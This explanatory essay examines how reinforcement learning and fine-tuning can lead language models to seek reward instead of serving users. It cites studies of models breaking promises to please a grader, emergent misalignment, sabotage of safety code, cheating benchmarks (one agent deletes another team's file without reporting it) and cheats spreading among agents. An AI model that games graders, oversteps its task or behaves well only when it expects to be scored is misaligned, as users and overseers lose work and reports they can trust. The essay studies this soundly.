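During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader may be a program that tests code, or a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Suppose a chatbot fixes a bug and gets a high score. It could have been aiming to help the user or to get the high score. Both aims can produce the same fix and therefore the same score, just as many reward functions can fit one person's behaviour.

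Training can still favour one motive over the other. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits that the reward doesn't target spread during this kind of training. Their mathematics leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it says:

change in a trait's share of attempts = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

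The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score higher than the rest. Suppose a model aims to please the grader in 1 percent of its attempts and to help the user in the other 99 percent. If both kinds of attempt always earn full marks, the covariance is zero and the percentages never change. The model's prior then determines which motive it ends up with, just as Ada and Ben kept their original opinions after three scoldings that fitted both rules.

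Now suppose the grader makes a mistake in 2 percent of tasks and gives the helpful answer no marks. Attempts made to please the grader still earn full marks, while helpful ones earn 98 percent on average. The first round of training raises the share of grader-pleasing attempts by only 0.02 of a percentage point. But their odds grow by a factor of 1/0.98 each round, so they reach half of all attempts after about 230 rounds and 99 percent after about 455. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a rare grading error can eventually change a model's motive.

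Variety in the training tasks may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. For example, running a program twice before submitting it earns reward only in programming tasks, while working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every kind of task. If a developer divides 1,000 rounds equally among 100 kinds of task, training strengthens the programming habit in only the ten programming rounds, but can strengthen the general strategy in all 1,000.

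Trying to help the user is also a strategy that works across tasks. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour both motives over narrow habits. Which of the two the model learns depends on how often the grader's scores differ from what users want and on what the model tended to do beforehand. Training can't reward a motive that appears in none of the model's attempts, much as Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero.

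### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model's motive is to help or to please the grader, researchers need a case in which the two motives lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by changing what models believed. The study used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

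For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained a copy of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| How often the model broke its promise | It believed the grader rewards finishing the task | It believed the grader rewards honesty |
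|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of breaking a promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The later version sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before it broke the promise. It evidently had the information it needed to keep its word, but whether it did so depended on what it believed about the grader.

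Højmark and colleagues describe two parties in the documents because their first attempts, which described only one, failed. A model that learns that the grader favors a certain style of code may adopt that style because it infers that users favor it too. Giving the grader and another party conflicting preferences rules out this explanation. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test, on short programming tasks, correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

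Another test used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership, while its choices between other parties changed much less. So the training seems to have strengthened a specific tendency to follow the grader, rather than just making the model more responsive to anything it had read.

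Models get further safety training before release, so these figures don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning does not always produce a reward-seeker. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or its graders too hard to exploit.

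### When a narrow lesson changes a model's whole conduct

Fine-tuning can also change a model's conduct in areas that the training examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected. But about 20 percent of its answers to a set of open questions unrelated to programming were also malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model never answered these questions that way. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

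The insecure code alone did not cause the result. In a comparison version, the assistant supplied code that was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a class on computer security, so supplying it did not betray the user. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

A learner that followed the size principle would not have reacted like this. All 6,000 examples concerned code, so under that principle they were astronomically stronger evidence for "write insecure code" than for "harm people whenever you can". The network must have had a strong bias towards the broader lesson.

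Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later investigated that bias by training models on examples of bad medical advice. They could confine the bad advice to medicine only by penalising the model for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it became broadly misaligned. The broad solution fitted the examples better for the same amount of change to the network's parameters, so ordinary training tends to find it first.

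This bias probably comes from pretraining. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is usually dishonest in other ways too, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn which kinds of conduct go together. Fine-tuning can then change many kinds of behaviour at once by making one kind of character more probable. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in GPT-4o. One internal pattern, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became stronger in the misaligned models. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

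Cheating during reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tests that resembled the company's real training tasks. The model then misbehaved in other ways, and in one test tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The prompts apparently changed what the cheating implied about the model's character. Højmark and colleagues caution that this remedy, called inoculation prompting, is only partial.

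The same learned prior can help developers. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the misalignment. OpenAI also reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved models' conduct on several other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The other models tested improved much less, perhaps because they already behaved well or the training data were not good enough.

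A learned prior that groups good conduct together lets a developer teach a lot with a few examples. It also lets a few bad examples, or a grader that rewards cheating, cause bad behavior in areas nobody thinks to check. Human character seems to have more independent parts, since a child who lies about a biscuit doesn't usually become cruel as well. But the models presumably picked up this grouping from people's sense that one betrayal reveals a person's whole character.

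### How often capable models cheat

If capable models have mostly the same knowledge of right and wrong, differences in their conduct must come mostly from something else. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

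| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Any of these models could presumably explain why it is wrong to delete a colleague's file. Yet the model at the bottom of the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the one at the top, and the rates for Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Models from one company probably learn from similar text, which suggests that later training explains much of the gap, although the models also differ in size and ability.

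AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports this interpretation. The institute found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat on hacking exercises, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and took the action anyway.

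These cases only loosely resemble those of the psychopaths in Cima's study, who know the rule and break it. AISI acknowledges that some of the models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. In the other cases, the written reasoning may not have produced the action.

Conduct also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 20,111 agents running on six leading models worked on tasks in groups. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. A child who sees her brother scolded for taking a toy can learn not to take toys, but these agents seem to have learned how to cheat. When Vaid gave agents a new task and an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with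 32 percent of those that had seen none. An agent's low cheating rate when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a group.

### Designed drives or a good learned prior

This evidence may mean that a machine needs drives of its own to act well, as people seem to need sympathy or respect for rules. Moral knowledge does little to make psychopaths, who lack such drives, behave well, and the later version of o3 behaved well mainly when it believed that good behaviour would score well. Byrnes's proposed social drives are an attempt to supply this missing motivation.

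But the reward in o3's training was already a designed drive, in that its developers chose what to reward, and the model focused increasingly on the grader. A sympathy drive would have the same problem, because training would favour whatever strategy scores best when the drive's detector for happy people is wrong. A learner that works more like a brain might avoid this, but choosing a kinder reward would not be enough.

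The other reading is that pretraining already supplies a usable idea of a good character, and fine-tuning only has to select it. This fits two findings: a few hundred examples can make a model's conduct better or worse, and some recent models have very low cheating rates even though their developers did not give them anything like human emotions. On this view, motivation still needs a bias, but the bias can be a learned prior about which kinds of conduct belong together. Fine-tuning and careful grading then have to protect that prior.

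The second reading seems better supported for today's language models. Its weakness is that a model might cheat rarely because it expects a grader to be watching. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that choice. Such a model could do very well on Gray Swan's test and still behave badly when it expected nobody to score its work.

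Researchers could test this by applying the belief-changing method to the models that cheat least. They would train one copy of each model on documents in which graders reward cheating and users want honest work, and another on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If both copies still cheated in about 1 percent of runs, the model's good conduct would not depend on pleasing the grader. If the first copy cheated far more often, the low rate would mostly reflect what the model expects graders to reward, and its developers would have to find another way to make it care about the user.
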